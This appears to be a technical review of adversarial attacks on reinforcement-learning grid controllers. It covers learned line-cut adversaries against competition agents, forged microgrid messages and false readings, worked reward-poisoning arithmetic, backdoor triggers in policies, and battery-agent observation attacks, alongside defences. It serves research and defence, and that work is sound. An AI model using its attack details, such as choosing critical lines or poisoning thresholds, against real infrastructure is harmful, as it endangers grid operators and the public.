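$$\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t),\quad a'_t=\pi'(s_t).$$

The controller earns a positive reward $r_t$ for each step in which the grid keeps running, a little more if line losses and generation changes are small, and nothing after a blackout. The adversary therefore gains a little by increasing losses and generation changes, but far more by causing an early blackout. Because its objective sums rewards over the whole run, the adversary can also learn to make a cut that looks harmless at first but overloads another line several steps later. The gradient attacks on readings don't account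 for later steps.

Pan and colleagues limited the adversary to one attack every 50 steps, or just over four hours of simulated time. The adversary could target only about a sixth of the lines, roughly ten on their main test grid of 36 substations and 59 lines. They also excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The controller therefore always had some chance to respond, although there might not be a good response available.

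Although the main attack is described as white-box, the adversary learns by trial and reward and computes nothing from the controller's parameters. It needs only a copy of the controller that runs in the simulator, which anyone can get when competition winners publish their agents.

### One cut is usually enough

The KAIST agent, named after a Korean university, won the L2RPN competition held in spring 2020. The PARL agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, won the one held later that year. A run lasts at most 864 steps, or three days.

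| Adversary | KAIST agent: reward | KAIST agent: steps survived | PARL agent: steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 738 | 864 |
| Random cuts | −67.6 | 55 | 104 |
| Random cuts, favouring loaded lines | −69.7 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned cuts | −80.8 | 35 | 7 |

A reward of 100 means perfectly optimised operation, and 0 is what an agent scores if it never acts on a grid that is not under attack. The PARL agent's rewards use a different scale, so only its survival times appear here.

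The KAIST agent lasted 703 fewer steps against the learned adversary and 683 fewer under random cuts from the same list. For this agent on this grid, losing a line mattered much more than which line it was. The choice of line made more difference on a smaller 14-bus grid, where the agent lasted 813 steps without an attack, 343 under random cuts and 160 under learned ones.

The results for the PARL agent are the strongest evidence that the adversary had learned something useful. The agent survived for 104 steps (nearly nine hours) under random line cuts, but for only 7 steps (35 minutes) under the trained adversary's cuts. Seven steps leave time for just one cut, and in most of the experiments the trained adversary needed only one to cause a blackout.

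In one comparison, Pan's team simulated the same line cut with and without the defence described below. Without it, another line was overloaded one step later, the grid became unstable at the sixth step, about half an hour after the cut, and a blackout soon followed. A disconnected line is visible in a control room, unlike a subtly false reading, but the simulation has no human operator who could use that half hour to respond.

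### Cuts that carry over to other agents

An attacker may not have the controller that a utility uses. Pan and colleagues therefore trained adversaries against one agent and tested them against others. They used the KAIST agent, the Nanyang agent that came third in the same competition, and a basic agent trained with D3QN, a variant of Q-learning. The table shows how many steps each agent survived. For each adversary, they ran the attack three times and kept the lowest score, so these numbers are more pessimistic than those above.

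| Adversary trained against | KAIST agent | Nanyang agent | D3QN agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Nanyang agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN agent | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against the KAIST agent did more damage to the Nanyang agent than the one trained against the Nanyang agent itself. By contrast, the attacks learned against the weak D3QN agent worked poorly on better agents. The D3QN agent fails early even without attacks, so the adversary probably had little to learn from it.

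Pan and colleagues conclude that their adversary had learned which lines are critical, not just how to exploit one agent's quirks, and that keeping the controller's code secret is therefore not a sufficient defence. Both conclusions seem right, but they weaken the paper's larger claim that the results highlight the fragility of RL. If the same cuts bring down several different controllers, much of the weakness may be in the grid. Engineers routinely simulate outages to find critical lines, and an attacker with a grid model could do the same without any RL.

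Comparing agents that face the same adversary gives better evidence about the controllers. The KAIST agent performed much better than the Nanyang agent without attacks, but the adversary trained against it made it fail in 18 steps, while the Nanyang agent lasted 98. A utility that chose between them on their unattacked scores would have picked the one that failed sooner. Pan's team suggest the Nanyang entry may have been helped by its design, which combines two agents and uses whichever one's action is better.

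### Training against the cuts

Pan's team then trained the KAIST agent further while an adversary cut lines, the same idea as adversarial training against false readings. They did this separately with three adversaries and tested each resulting agent against all three. The table again shows how many steps each agent survived.

| Trained against | No attack | Random cuts | Cuts favouring loaded lines | Learned cuts |
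|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned cuts | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

(The untrained agent's 46 steps under learned cuts differ from the 35 above because this is a separate evaluation.)

Training against the learned adversary improved the agent's results in every test. Without attacks, the agent finished every run and its reward rose from 41.2 to 56.3. Under learned cuts, it survived 333 steps, about seven times as long as before. With one cut every 50 steps, it withstood about six cuts instead of failing after the first.

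Even so, it kept the grid running for only about 28 hours of a three-day run. Its reward under attack rose from −76.5 to −39.0, still well below what an agent that does nothing earns on an unattacked grid.

In the rows for random training, the agents got somewhat better at surviving random cuts, but against learned cuts they lasted 24 and 39 steps, no longer than the agent with no such training. This should worry anyone who uses random outages as a security test, because an agent can train on hundreds of ordinary line failures and still be unprepared for an attacker who picks the most damaging one.

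The defended agent also faced a fixed adversary, which is an easier opponent than a real attacker would be. Pan and colleagues left repeated retraining of the adversary and controller against each other for future work. An attacker who obtained the defended agent could train a new adversary against it. The 333 steps measure how the agent copes with an attack it has trained against, and a new attack might do considerably more damage.

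### The competitions' own opponents

L2RPN had introduced an opponent before Pan's experiment. In the robustness track of the late-2020 competition, agents had to keep the grid running while a program disconnected lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe its design. It cuts one line a day at a random time and keeps it out for four hours. It chooses among ten lines that the agents had already seen go out for maintenance, and line $i$ has a chance of selection proportional to

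$$\frac{\rho_{i,t}}{\alpha_i},$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the line's current loading and $\alpha_i$ its average loading. Lines under unusual stress are therefore likelier targets, but the division by the average stops the opponent from picking the same few busy lines every time. Pan's "favouring loaded lines" baseline follows this idea.

The designers wanted agents to prepare for the N-1 problem. Operators run real grids by the N-1 rule, which requires the system to keep working normally after the loss of any single component. The designers also considered training the opponent, but didn't try it because they would have needed reliable and varied agents to train it against. Pan's adversary is roughly a trained opponent of this kind.

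It also attacks nearly six times as often. The same PARL agent that lasted 104 to 155 steps under Pan's random cuts had won a competition with week-long runs and one cut a day. If each outage lasts about four hours, a cut every 50 steps leaves the grid short of a line almost permanently, and the agent gets little time to return to a safe arrangement. (This can't explain the seven-step failure, which involved only one cut.)

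Later competitions kept the opponent mild. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the organisers feared that an overly aggressive opponent would turn the contest into an unrealistic game and discourage people from entering. They again let the opponent attack only one line at a time, though each outage now lasted between two and eight hours. The 2022 competition moved to a grid of 118 substations and 186 lines, as *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) describes. The 2023 competition repeated this design, and both included an opponent. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) dates the series to 2019 to 2023.

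Entrants adapted to these attacks. Van der Sar and colleagues describe three search programs that the winning team of 2023 used to build its list of useful actions. The first looked for the best action when a line was overloaded, the second for the best action just after an attack, and the third for actions that would reduce the effect of a future attack. Preparing for attacks in advance is closer to how operators think about outages than waiting for an overload.

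### Would a controller without learning have survived?

Pan's team attacked only RL agents. Cutting lines harms any controller, so their results can't show whether learning made the harm worse. Tests with untrained opponents do compare RL agents with controllers that don't learn. Van der Sar and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, on a 14-substation grid. Their non-learning "greedy" controller simulates every permitted action whenever a line nears its limit, then takes the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading.

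| Controller | Time survived, no opponent | Time survived, with opponent | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% | 91% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% | 91% |
| RL (PPO), trained without opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% | 95% |
| RL (PPO), trained with opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% | 90% |

Against the opponent, every controller lost at least nine-tenths of its survival time, and none completed a run. The greedy controller lasted longest, about two and a half days of a roughly four-week run. The RL agents failed sooner, but they were also weaker to begin with. There is little sign that learning made the controllers more vulnerable to line cuts, whereas in the experiments with false readings, the attacks hurt RL voltage policies far more than a conventional controller.

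The survey also combined the best settings it found into one agent and trained it against the opponent for five times as long. The agent survived 8.6% of the time, slightly less than greedy search. The survey concludes that agents struggle under these attacks, but says the opponent's settings are probably too harsh and suggests rerunning the tests with a more balanced opponent. It cites *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), which found in experiments that disabling certain lines leaves the network almost entirely inoperable. A failure is evidence of a weak controller only if some action could have saved the grid.

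With 133 actions to choose from, greedy search survived 9.0% of the time against the opponent, but with only nine it survived 9.9%, which supports that suspicion. If the longer list had contained better actions, it should have helped. Saving the grid may also have required a sequence of moves, and greedy search looks only one step ahead.

Some failures are clearly the controller's fault, because another controller survived the same attack. *PowRL* (2022) describes an RL agent that was the only one in its comparison to survive a test week with one of the strongest attacks of the 2020 competition. The agents that failed included the competition's winner.

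Competition results suggest that learning can even help against cuts. In the 2020 robustness track, an expert system built by the organisers scored about 25 and Baidu's winning agent scored 59.26, according to Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. On that scale 0 is the do-nothing agent and 80 means completing a run. Omnes and colleagues ran several agents with and without the daily cuts:

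| Agent | Score, no opponent | Score, with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's winner | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Second place | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third place | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Top entrant from the earlier competition, which had no opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Simple rule: reconnect lines when possible | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The simple rule lost more than half its score. The three agents built for a competition with an opponent lost less, while the one from the earlier competition lost two-thirds. Omnes and colleagues think this suggests that preparing for cuts works, but warn that one agent from the earlier competition isn't enough to settle it. The scores understate the damage to the grid because they measure an agent's advantage over doing nothing, and the cuts hurt the do-nothing agent too.

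All of the top ten in that track simulated their actions before taking them. One of the top five used no learning and only tested a prepared list of actions, much as the second-placed team of 2022 did. A prepared list also avoids the main problem with greedy search, which is the time it takes to check every action. In the survey's test, greedy search took 370 milliseconds to check 133 actions, compared with 2 milliseconds for the neural network. At the same speed, greedy search would need about three minutes of each five-minute step to check the 65,000 actions of the 36-substation grid.

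Testing a learned adversary against a greedy-search controller would answer the question more directly. Pan's method does not require the target to be an RL agent, because the adversary only needs to run the target in a simulator. Until someone reports that test, the cautious reading is that transmission controllers of all kinds cope badly with well-chosen line cuts, and that how a controller prepares for them matters more than whether it was trained.

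Operators already prepare for line cuts by following the N-1 rule, under which a single cut shouldn't cause a blackout. An agent that loses the grid to one cut was therefore probably running it in a condition operators would not accept. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the basic L2RPN rules require only that the grid be safe with every line in place. Controllers that don't use learning can also include the N-1 check. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) modified a rule-based agent from the 2020 competition to prefer actions that keep the grid safe after one further line loss and to restore the grid's normal layout in calm periods. Together, these changes raised its performance by up to 27%. But the check requires many extra simulations for every candidate action, and Omnes and colleagues warn that operators can't run them all in real time as forecasts become more detailed.

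### What the test grid leaves out

Pan and colleagues describe their grids as approaching the size of real ones and expect the results to carry over. That is optimistic, because the 36-substation grid is about a third of a standard 118-bus test network, and national transmission grids have thousands of substations. On a small grid, each line carries a larger share of the power and there are fewer routes around a cut line, so one cut probably does more damage than it would on a large, well-connected grid. A larger grid would, however, give the attacker more lines to choose from.

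The simulator ends a run if any customer loses supply, so a "blackout" in these results may mean that a single substation lost power. Operators of a real grid would rather disconnect some customers deliberately than let a failure spread. The KAIST agent also came from a competition that allowed only changes to the grid's connections, so it had not learned to adjust the output of power stations, which is the usual remedy when switching isn't enough.

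In other respects the simulator understates the risk. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) points out that L2RPN agents try to prevent overloaded lines, but nobody assesses whether the resulting grid is stable. Grid2Op automatically controls voltage and the balance between generation and demand. The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with poorly damped oscillations and a fast rise in voltage, and according to the paper, the operators' attempts to damp the oscillations appear to have made matters worse. A controller could pass every overload test in Grid2Op and still respond to a line cut in a way that sets off this kind of failure.

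The attacker in these experiments must also be able to disconnect lines repeatedly, either by damaging them or by sending commands to their breakers. Someone who can do that threatens a grid no matter what controls it. A copy of the controller adds to the threat because the attacker can test cuts on it in advance to learn how it responds to each one and which it handles worst.

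## Microgrid controllers attacked through rewards, hidden triggers and messages

Unlike line cuts, poisoned rewards and hidden triggers work only on controllers trained by machine learning. One of the few grid studies to include these attacks uses a microgrid. Microgrids are also easier to disturb than larger grids because they have little inertia to slow a disturbance, and in many designs the generators and batteries coordinate through messages that an intruder could alter.

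### What secondary control does

A microgrid that has separated from the main grid must hold its own voltage and frequency. The inverter at each source reacts first, through a local rule called droop control that imitates a spinning generator:

$$f_i=f_{n,i}-m_iP_i,\qquad V_i=V_{n,i}-n_iQ_i.$$

$P_i$ is the active power that source $i$ delivers, $Q_i$ is its reactive power (which mainly affects voltage), and $m_i$ and $n_i$ are fixed settings. The reference values $f_{n,i}$ and $V_{n,i}$ are the source's frequency and voltage with no load. Droop needs no communication, but it leaves a steady error. If frequency falls by 0.5 hertz between zero and full output, a 60-hertz microgrid at 60% output runs at 59.7 hertz and stays there.

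Secondary control removes the error by moving the reference values, in this case by raising $f_n$ to 60.3. In a central design, one controller reads the frequency $f$ at the most important bus and sends every source the same correction,

$$\delta f=K_p\,(f_{\text{ref}}-f)+K_i\int (f_{\text{ref}}-f)\,dt .$$

The integral keeps changing until the reading equals the nominal value. If the reading is 0.1 hertz above the true frequency, the true frequency settles 0.1 hertz below the nominal value, and nothing in the controller's own data looks wrong.

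A central controller is also a single point of failure, so many newer designs give each source its own secondary controller. With RL, one deep Q-network (DQN) can coordinate the whole microgrid, or each source can have its own learning agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Model-Free Secondary Frequency Control of Widespread Islanded Microgrid* tests DQN and PPO agents on a simulated microgrid with 300 small sources.

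### False messages between sources

In the conventional distributed design, each source compares its voltage with the nominal value and with the voltages its neighbours report. Leaving out the terms that share reactive power, the reference value changes at the rate

$$\dot V_{n,i}=-c\Big[g_i\,(V_i-V_{\text{ref}})+\sum_{j}(V_i-V_j)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours, $c$ sets the speed, and $g_i$ says how much weight the source gives to the nominal value. Take a source with $g_i=1$ and one neighbour, which is really at 1.00 but appears in a forged message at 1.10. The bracket reaches zero when $V_i=(1.00+1.10)/2=1.05$, so half the false error ends up in the real voltage. Some sources have $g_i=0$ and simply follow their neighbours, and such a source would go all the way to 1.10. Its own honest messages then pass the error on.

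*Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) studies attacks on these low-bandwidth links in a microgrid with ten sources. The attacker does not tamper with the fast voltage and current loops inside each inverter, but these loops, operating normally, turn the corrupted secondary signals into physical disturbances.

Learning agents may also exchange model parameters. In federated learning, several owners train a model together by sending each other these parameters instead of raw data. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) warns that an attack on one local model may spread to the others this way, and that it can be hard to spot because honest local models also differ. If ten participants simply average their updates, one of them can shift the average by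 any amount by sending an update ten times that size. Unlike a forged voltage message, which does harm only while it lasts, a forged update stays in the policy after the intruder has gone.

### Learned agents that did better than conventional control

In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* (2023), Shereen, Kazari and Dán of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm compared learned and conventional secondary controllers that received false data. They simulated a 380-volt microgrid with four inverter-connected sources and trained one agent per source to set its voltage reference. They trained one version with PPO and another with A2C, each for 25,000 episodes of 1.2 seconds. A conventional controller handled frequency in every case.

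The attacker could falsify voltage readings by up to 10% of nominal (38 volts) and frequency readings by up to 0.6 hertz. It knew the microgrid's layout and electrical parameters, used them to build a simulation, and trained its own RL agent in that simulation to maximize total voltage deviation. Since an attacker might guess wrong about which controller the operator uses, the team also tested each attack on the other controllers. The table gives the maximum voltage deviation as a share of nominal voltage.

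| Attack trained against | Conventional, shares readings | Conventional, own readings only | RL (PPO) | RL (A2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, shares readings | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.089 |
| Conventional, own readings only | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| RL (PPO) | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| RL (A2C) | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.068 |

The voltage strayed by up to 64 volts under the conventional controller that shares readings, and by up to 25 volts under the PPO agents, which is still outside the 5% band that the agents' reward favours. Falsifying readings at only two of the four sources did nearly as much damage as falsifying all of them.

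This is the opposite of what Chen, Arnold and colleagues found on larger grids, where the same 5% errors hurt learned voltage policies far more than a conventional one. The inputs probably explain some of the difference. Each KTH agent sees only four numbers, the local voltage and frequency at two successive moments, so an attacker has few readings to combine. The agents also exchange no messages. When the conventional design ignores its neighbours, its worst case falls from 0.169 to 0.133 (second column of the table). That still leaves about half of the gap unexplained for A2C and nearly two-thirds for PPO.

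Shereen and colleagues attribute the rest to randomness in the learned agents' outputs, which makes an attack on them harder to learn. This can't fully explain the difference, because attacks learned against the conventional controllers also did much less damage to the RL agents. A simpler explanation is that the conventional controller has an integral term. It keeps adjusting until the false reading matches the target, so a lasting error of 0.1 moves the true voltage by about 0.1, and an attack that varies over time can move it further. The learned agents set a voltage reference directly from their latest readings, so they don't accumulate error in this way. False readings have less effect on a controller that responds weakly to its readings, but such a controller may also be slow to correct a real voltage problem, and a utility would want to see test results for both.

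The table also shows that the attacks were not the worst possible, because an attacker who trained against the PPO agents caused a deviation of only 0.048, less than one who trained against a different controller. A better attacker might exceed 0.066, the largest deviation this method found.

Surprisingly, random errors harmed the conventional controller that shares readings more than trained attacks harmed the RL agents. This happened because the team drew the errors from between zero and the maximum, so every false reading was too high, by half the maximum on average, and the controller's integral term follows a steady bias.

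The KTH comparison could have included a stronger conventional controller. The learned agents beat two conventional controllers, but neither of those could filter its neighbours' messages on this microgrid. The second was meant to discard suspicious messages, but that method needs more communication links than this microgrid has, so it relied on its own readings instead. In other designs, each source keeps a trust score for every neighbour, and *DynaTrust-VVC* (2026) proposes trust-based detection for voltage control by several agents. *Lyapunov-based Resilient Secondary Synchronization Strategy of AC Microgrids* (2025) proposes distributed control designed to withstand even false data that grow exponentially, without first identifying which component the attacker controls.

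Agents that do cooperate seem to fare worse. *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) simulates a 14-bus microgrid with six inverter-connected sources at Florida International University. The agents rely on shared measurements, communication and reward feedback. The controller worked satisfactorily in normal conditions, but both false measurements and altered voltage references disrupted the agents' coordination and led to instability. The altered references are weak evidence against learning, since they replace the policy's output and would disturb a conventional controller too. The false measurements are stronger evidence, and suggest that the resilience in the KTH experiment doesn't extend to every team of learning agents.

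### How a false reward changes what a controller does

Take an invented controller facing low voltage. It can raise its reference, which truly earns a reward of $+1$, or hold, which earns 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each decision ends the episode, so that the update from Q-learning loses its term for future states:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q).$$

A trained controller with learning rate $\alpha=0.1$ has $Q(\text{raise})=1$ and $Q(\text{hold})=0.2$. An attacker then flips the sign of the reward for raising, making it $-1$. The first false reward lowers $Q(\text{raise})$ to $1+0.1(-1-1)=0.8$, and the next four lower it to 0.62, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.18. Holding then has the higher Q-value, so the controller stops correcting low voltage.

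The attacker could also stop there. A controller that always picks the highest Q-value will not try raising again, so it never receives the true reward that would correct its estimate. One exploratory try would repair the damage by lifting $Q(\text{raise})$ back to 0.26. But controllers that learn in service often explore very little, because random actions on a live grid are risky, so a poisoned value lasts longer.

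An attacker may be able to corrupt only some of the rewards. If a fraction $p$ of them is false, the estimate settles on average at

$$(1-p)\,r_{\text{true}}+p\,r_{\text{false}}.$$

In the example this is $1-2p$, so the attacker has to flip more than 40% of the rewards for raising. The reward in the KTH study would be much easier to poison. It gives 0.05 for a perfect voltage, $-0.1$ for a voltage 10% too low, and $-20$ for a voltage outside the range from 80% to 120% of nominal. If a Q-learning controller used that reward, and we again ignore later steps, a false $-20$ in fewer than one step in a hundred would make the perfect action look worse than the one that leaves voltage 10% low. Checking that rewards stay within their normal range would not help, since $-20$ is a legitimate value. Capping the penalty at $-1$ would raise the share of rewards the attacker must falsify to about 14%,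 but it would also weaken the controller's incentive to avoid dangerous voltages.

If the software calculates the reward from measured voltage, a false voltage reading corrupts both the observation and the reward, so an attacker may not need separate access to the reward.

Changing the reward does not affect a policy that has stopped learning, because such a policy takes only observations as input.

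### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A backdoored policy has to satisfy two conditions. For ordinary observations $o$ it behaves like a clean policy, and for observations that carry the trigger $\delta$ it takes the attacker's chosen action:

$$\pi_{\text{bd}}(o)\approx\pi_{\text{clean}}(o),\qquad \pi_{\text{bd}}(f_\delta(o))=a_{\text{target}},$$

where $f_\delta$ adds the trigger. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes how an earlier attack called TrojDRL achieves this. The attacker inserts some samples containing the trigger into training and changes their rewards so that the target action pays best. The other samples still teach the normal task. A neural network can learn both, because observations with the trigger look different enough from the rest that fitting them hardly changes its other outputs. Later attacks poison only the training states that influence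 the policy most, and need far fewer false samples.

A trigger might be a combination of readings that occurs by chance once in ten million steps. A thousand test episodes of 240 steps, the length in the KTH study, would contain 240,000 steps and have about a 2% chance of including it. If the trigger did occur, it would cause one odd action, whose effect would be averaged over a thousand episodes. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) explains that a trigger can also be a sequence of events, which is even less likely to occur by chance. The paper also notes that one agent's deviation can disrupt the others in a cooperating team, so a backdoor in one source's policy may be enough to upset a microgrid.

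The attacker still has to produce the trigger after the controller goes into service. In a video game, that takes only a few changed pixels, and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* points out that most experiments use games or simplified tasks in which the attacker controls everything the policy sees. Its own attack worked on a real wheeled robot, with a printed pattern as the trigger. On a microgrid, the attacker would have to falsify readings or cause a real electrical event that the sensors register, and meter noise might spoil a subtle pattern. The attacker therefore still needs access to the site, but with a backdoor in place, a brief, harmless-looking signal could do what would otherwise take a calculated attack.

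### The National Laboratory of the Rockies study

*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* covers many of these attacks in a single study. It appeared at the Resilience Week conference in November 2025, and the US National Laboratory of the Rockies lists it among its publications. The target is a simulated DQN agent that keeps voltage and frequency stable across an islanded microgrid. The attacks are false data injection, spoofing (forged signals that appear to come from a legitimate device), triggered backdoors, reward poisoning, and combinations that target observations and commands simultaneously.

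The study measures the loss of reward, the deviation in frequency and voltage, and a composite index of system stability. Its abstract gives no numerical results. Subtle attacks, including those that depend on the grid's state or change the reward, degraded control significantly while evading conventional monitoring. Large sensor attacks left the controller without usable information about the microgrid but were easier for operators to detect. Attacks on several channels at once also had severe effects, including temporary instability in voltage and frequency.

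The contrast between subtle and large attacks is believable, because an alarm that checks each reading against fixed limits will catch a voltage of zero but miss one that is 3% off. An operator who knows the sensors have failed can also switch to a simpler control method, while a controller that is slightly wrong keeps running.

The reward-poisoning result is harder to interpret. The abstract describes attacks on the channels of "the trained DQN" and doesn't mention retraining. If the network had stopped learning, false rewards couldn't have changed its actions. They would still have lowered the study's first metric, because the falsified rewards are lower even when voltage and frequency are perfect. The attack could have harmed the microgrid itself only if the controller kept learning or the researchers retrained it on the false rewards. A rise in voltage or frequency deviation under reward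 poisoning alone would show such harm.

The backdoor result is similarly ambiguous. A backdoor in the usual sense comes from poisoned training or edited parameters. If the trained network was unchanged, a "strategically triggered" attack would consist of false data injected when the grid reaches a chosen state. That threat is real, but conventional controllers face it too, and inspecting the policy would not reveal it. Until these points are clear, the study is better evidence about false data and combined attacks than about corrupted learning.

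### Why researchers study poisoning less

In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on machine learning in power systems and found much less work on poisoning than on false inputs to trained models. They attribute this to researchers assuming that training is secure. Chen, Arnold and colleagues state this assumption openly, arguing that operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm, so attackers would target its inputs instead.

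Poisoning experiments also take longer to run, because researchers have to retrain the controller to see the effect of a false training sample, whereas they can see the effect of a false reading at the next step. General RL research has still produced a large literature on poisoned rewards, actions and environments, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) summarises, so the shortage of poisoning studies is specific to grids.

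Agah and colleagues found one RL example, an agent that sets energy prices to maximise profit. Gunn and colleagues altered the agent's recorded experience to reverse the estimated gradient, so each training step moved the policy away from improvement. Such poisoning can stall the agent's learning, make it lose money or raise peak demand.

The assumption that training is secure is reasonable for a controller that one company trains once, on its own computers, in a simulator it wrote, but it is weaker for microgrids. Agah and colleagues argue that training with several agents creates more places to attack and doesn't fit the traditional picture of one secure training centre. They also expect grid models to need fast and frequent updates as renewable output and weather change, and each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the training.

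### Protecting training and the stored policy

The most direct protection against reward poisoning is to freeze the policy before it goes into service, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ to zero. However, a frozen policy can't adapt when someone adds a battery or a line changes. An operator can get most of the benefit of learning by recording data in service, retraining offline, testing the new version and then replacing the old one. The recordings can still contain false data, but the operator has time to look for it.

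The reward in grid data usually comes from a known formula, so the owner can recalculate it from the raw measurements and reject any sample where the recorded reward differs. This check detects edited rewards, but not falsified voltage measurements used to calculate them. Detecting those requires a second meter or a test of whether the recorded voltages and power flows are consistent with each other.

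A digital signature on the policy file lets the inverter refuse a file altered after the developer signed it, but does not protect against poisoning before that point. To protect earlier stages, developers can also sign the training data, the reward formula and the simulator, so that an investigator can later establish which versions produced which policy.

After a suspected attack, the owner can retrain from a trusted copy. This is not a great burden for a small microgrid, because the KTH agents' 25,000 episodes add up to a little over eight hours of simulated operation. The trusted copy has to include the data and the simulator, because retraining on poisoned data would recreate the fault. Starting from scratch is also safer than continuing to train the suspect policy. Clean data never contain the trigger, so further training on them is unlikely to remove the network's response to it.

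Researchers have proposed ways to detect a backdoor in a policy that is already running. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) looks for it in the neural network's internal activity rather than in its actions, and *BehaviorGuard* is another online defence. Both come from general RL research. Another approach is to train a controller to counteract attacks that get through. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for attacks on voltage set-points, which can make an undefended system unstable, and validates the result on a real-time test bed. But several parties take part in training this controller, so its own updates would need the same protection.

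If any of these defences raises an alarm, a microgrid operator can return the references to their nominal values and accept a small error until someone has checked the policy, because droop control works without the secondary controller. In the earlier example, the microgrid would run at 59.7 hertz during the check.

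## Building and battery controllers misled into shifting demand

A few hundred thousand home batteries could disturb a national grid if they all started charging in the same second. Energy companies already want such devices to act together for demand response, in which customers' equipment draws less power when supply is short and more when it is plentiful. In *CityLearn*, Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues (2020) say that buildings account for about 70% of US electricity demand and that demand response could lower the peaks by about 20%. They built CityLearn, a simulator of buildings with batteries and other storage, so that researchers could compare RL controllers for demand response.

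A load-altering attack makes many electrical devices change their demand at a harmful moment. The attacker can switch the devices directly or mislead whatever controls them. *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) describes an attack that falsifies the temperature readings of internet-connected heating and cooling units located where the grid's voltage is least stable. In *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems*, Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri (2023) study an attack on software that learns how customers respond to payments for using less electricity. The attacker poisons the learning process by tampering with the payments, the notices to customers or the recorded responses. They designed the attack using data from New York University's campus buildings.

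### Attacks on one house battery

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) trained RL agents to run the battery of a single house in CityLearn. Every hour for a simulated year, the agent read 31 values, including the time, the weather and its forecast, electricity prices, the house's consumption and the battery's charge, and decided how much to charge or discharge. The main target of the attacks was a PPO agent that chose among 20 fixed levels. A second agent, trained with SAC, could choose any level.

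The attacker could alter the readings and, in the main tests, knew the policy's parameters. The scores are relative to the same house without a smart controller, so 1.00 means the agent brings no improvement and lower is better. "Ramping" measures how sharply demand changes from hour to hour.

| Attack on the 20-level agent | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
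| Untargeted, first method | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, second method | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Targeted | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted attacks, which aim only to make the agent choose a different action, changed about 99% of its choices, yet the house still used less electricity than it would have with no controller. Most of the new actions were close to the old ones, such as charging slightly less. The share of actions changed is therefore a poor measure of damage.

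For the targeted attack, the team trained another agent with the reward reversed, so it learned the most harmful action for each hour. They then altered the readings until the victim chose that action. Consumption rose to more than three times the level without a controller. A battery can't use up that much energy, so the score presumably counts power drawn from the grid without subtracting what the battery sends back. The attack was also obvious, because it needed errors about ten times larger than the untargeted attacks did and moved the temperature readings by several degrees every hour.

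### Combining the two attacks

Broda-Milian and colleagues wanted most of the harm of a targeted attack with errors nearer the size of an untargeted one. Their "bifurcation" method sorts the agent's actions into charging and discharging, and keeps only the best score in each group:

$$z_{\text{charge}}=\max_{i\in\text{charge}}z_i,\qquad z_{\text{discharge}}=\max_{i\in\text{discharge}}z_i.$$

An ordinary gradient attack then searches for errors that put the wrong group ahead. Suppose an agent scores charging at 60% as 2.0, charging at 50% as 1.9, discharging at 20% as 1.2 and discharging fully as 0.3 (invented numbers). An untargeted attack only has to close a gap of 0.1, but it achieves almost nothing because the battery still charges at nearly the same rate. Forcing a full discharge means closing a gap of 1.7. The combined attack targets whichever discharge action is easiest to reach, so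 it only has to close a gap of 0.8 to make the battery discharge instead of charge.

The SAC agent produces a single output $y$, which is positive for charging and negative for discharging. The team gave the attack the pair $(y,-y)$ in place of a list of scores. This makes the attack push the output towards the opposite sign, whereas a direct attack only pushes it away from its current value.

The next table shows both versions with errors of up to 5% of the range of most readings.

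| Agent and attack | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 27% |
| SAC, combined | 1.24 | 1.93 | 95.7% |
| 20-level PPO, direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 4.2% |
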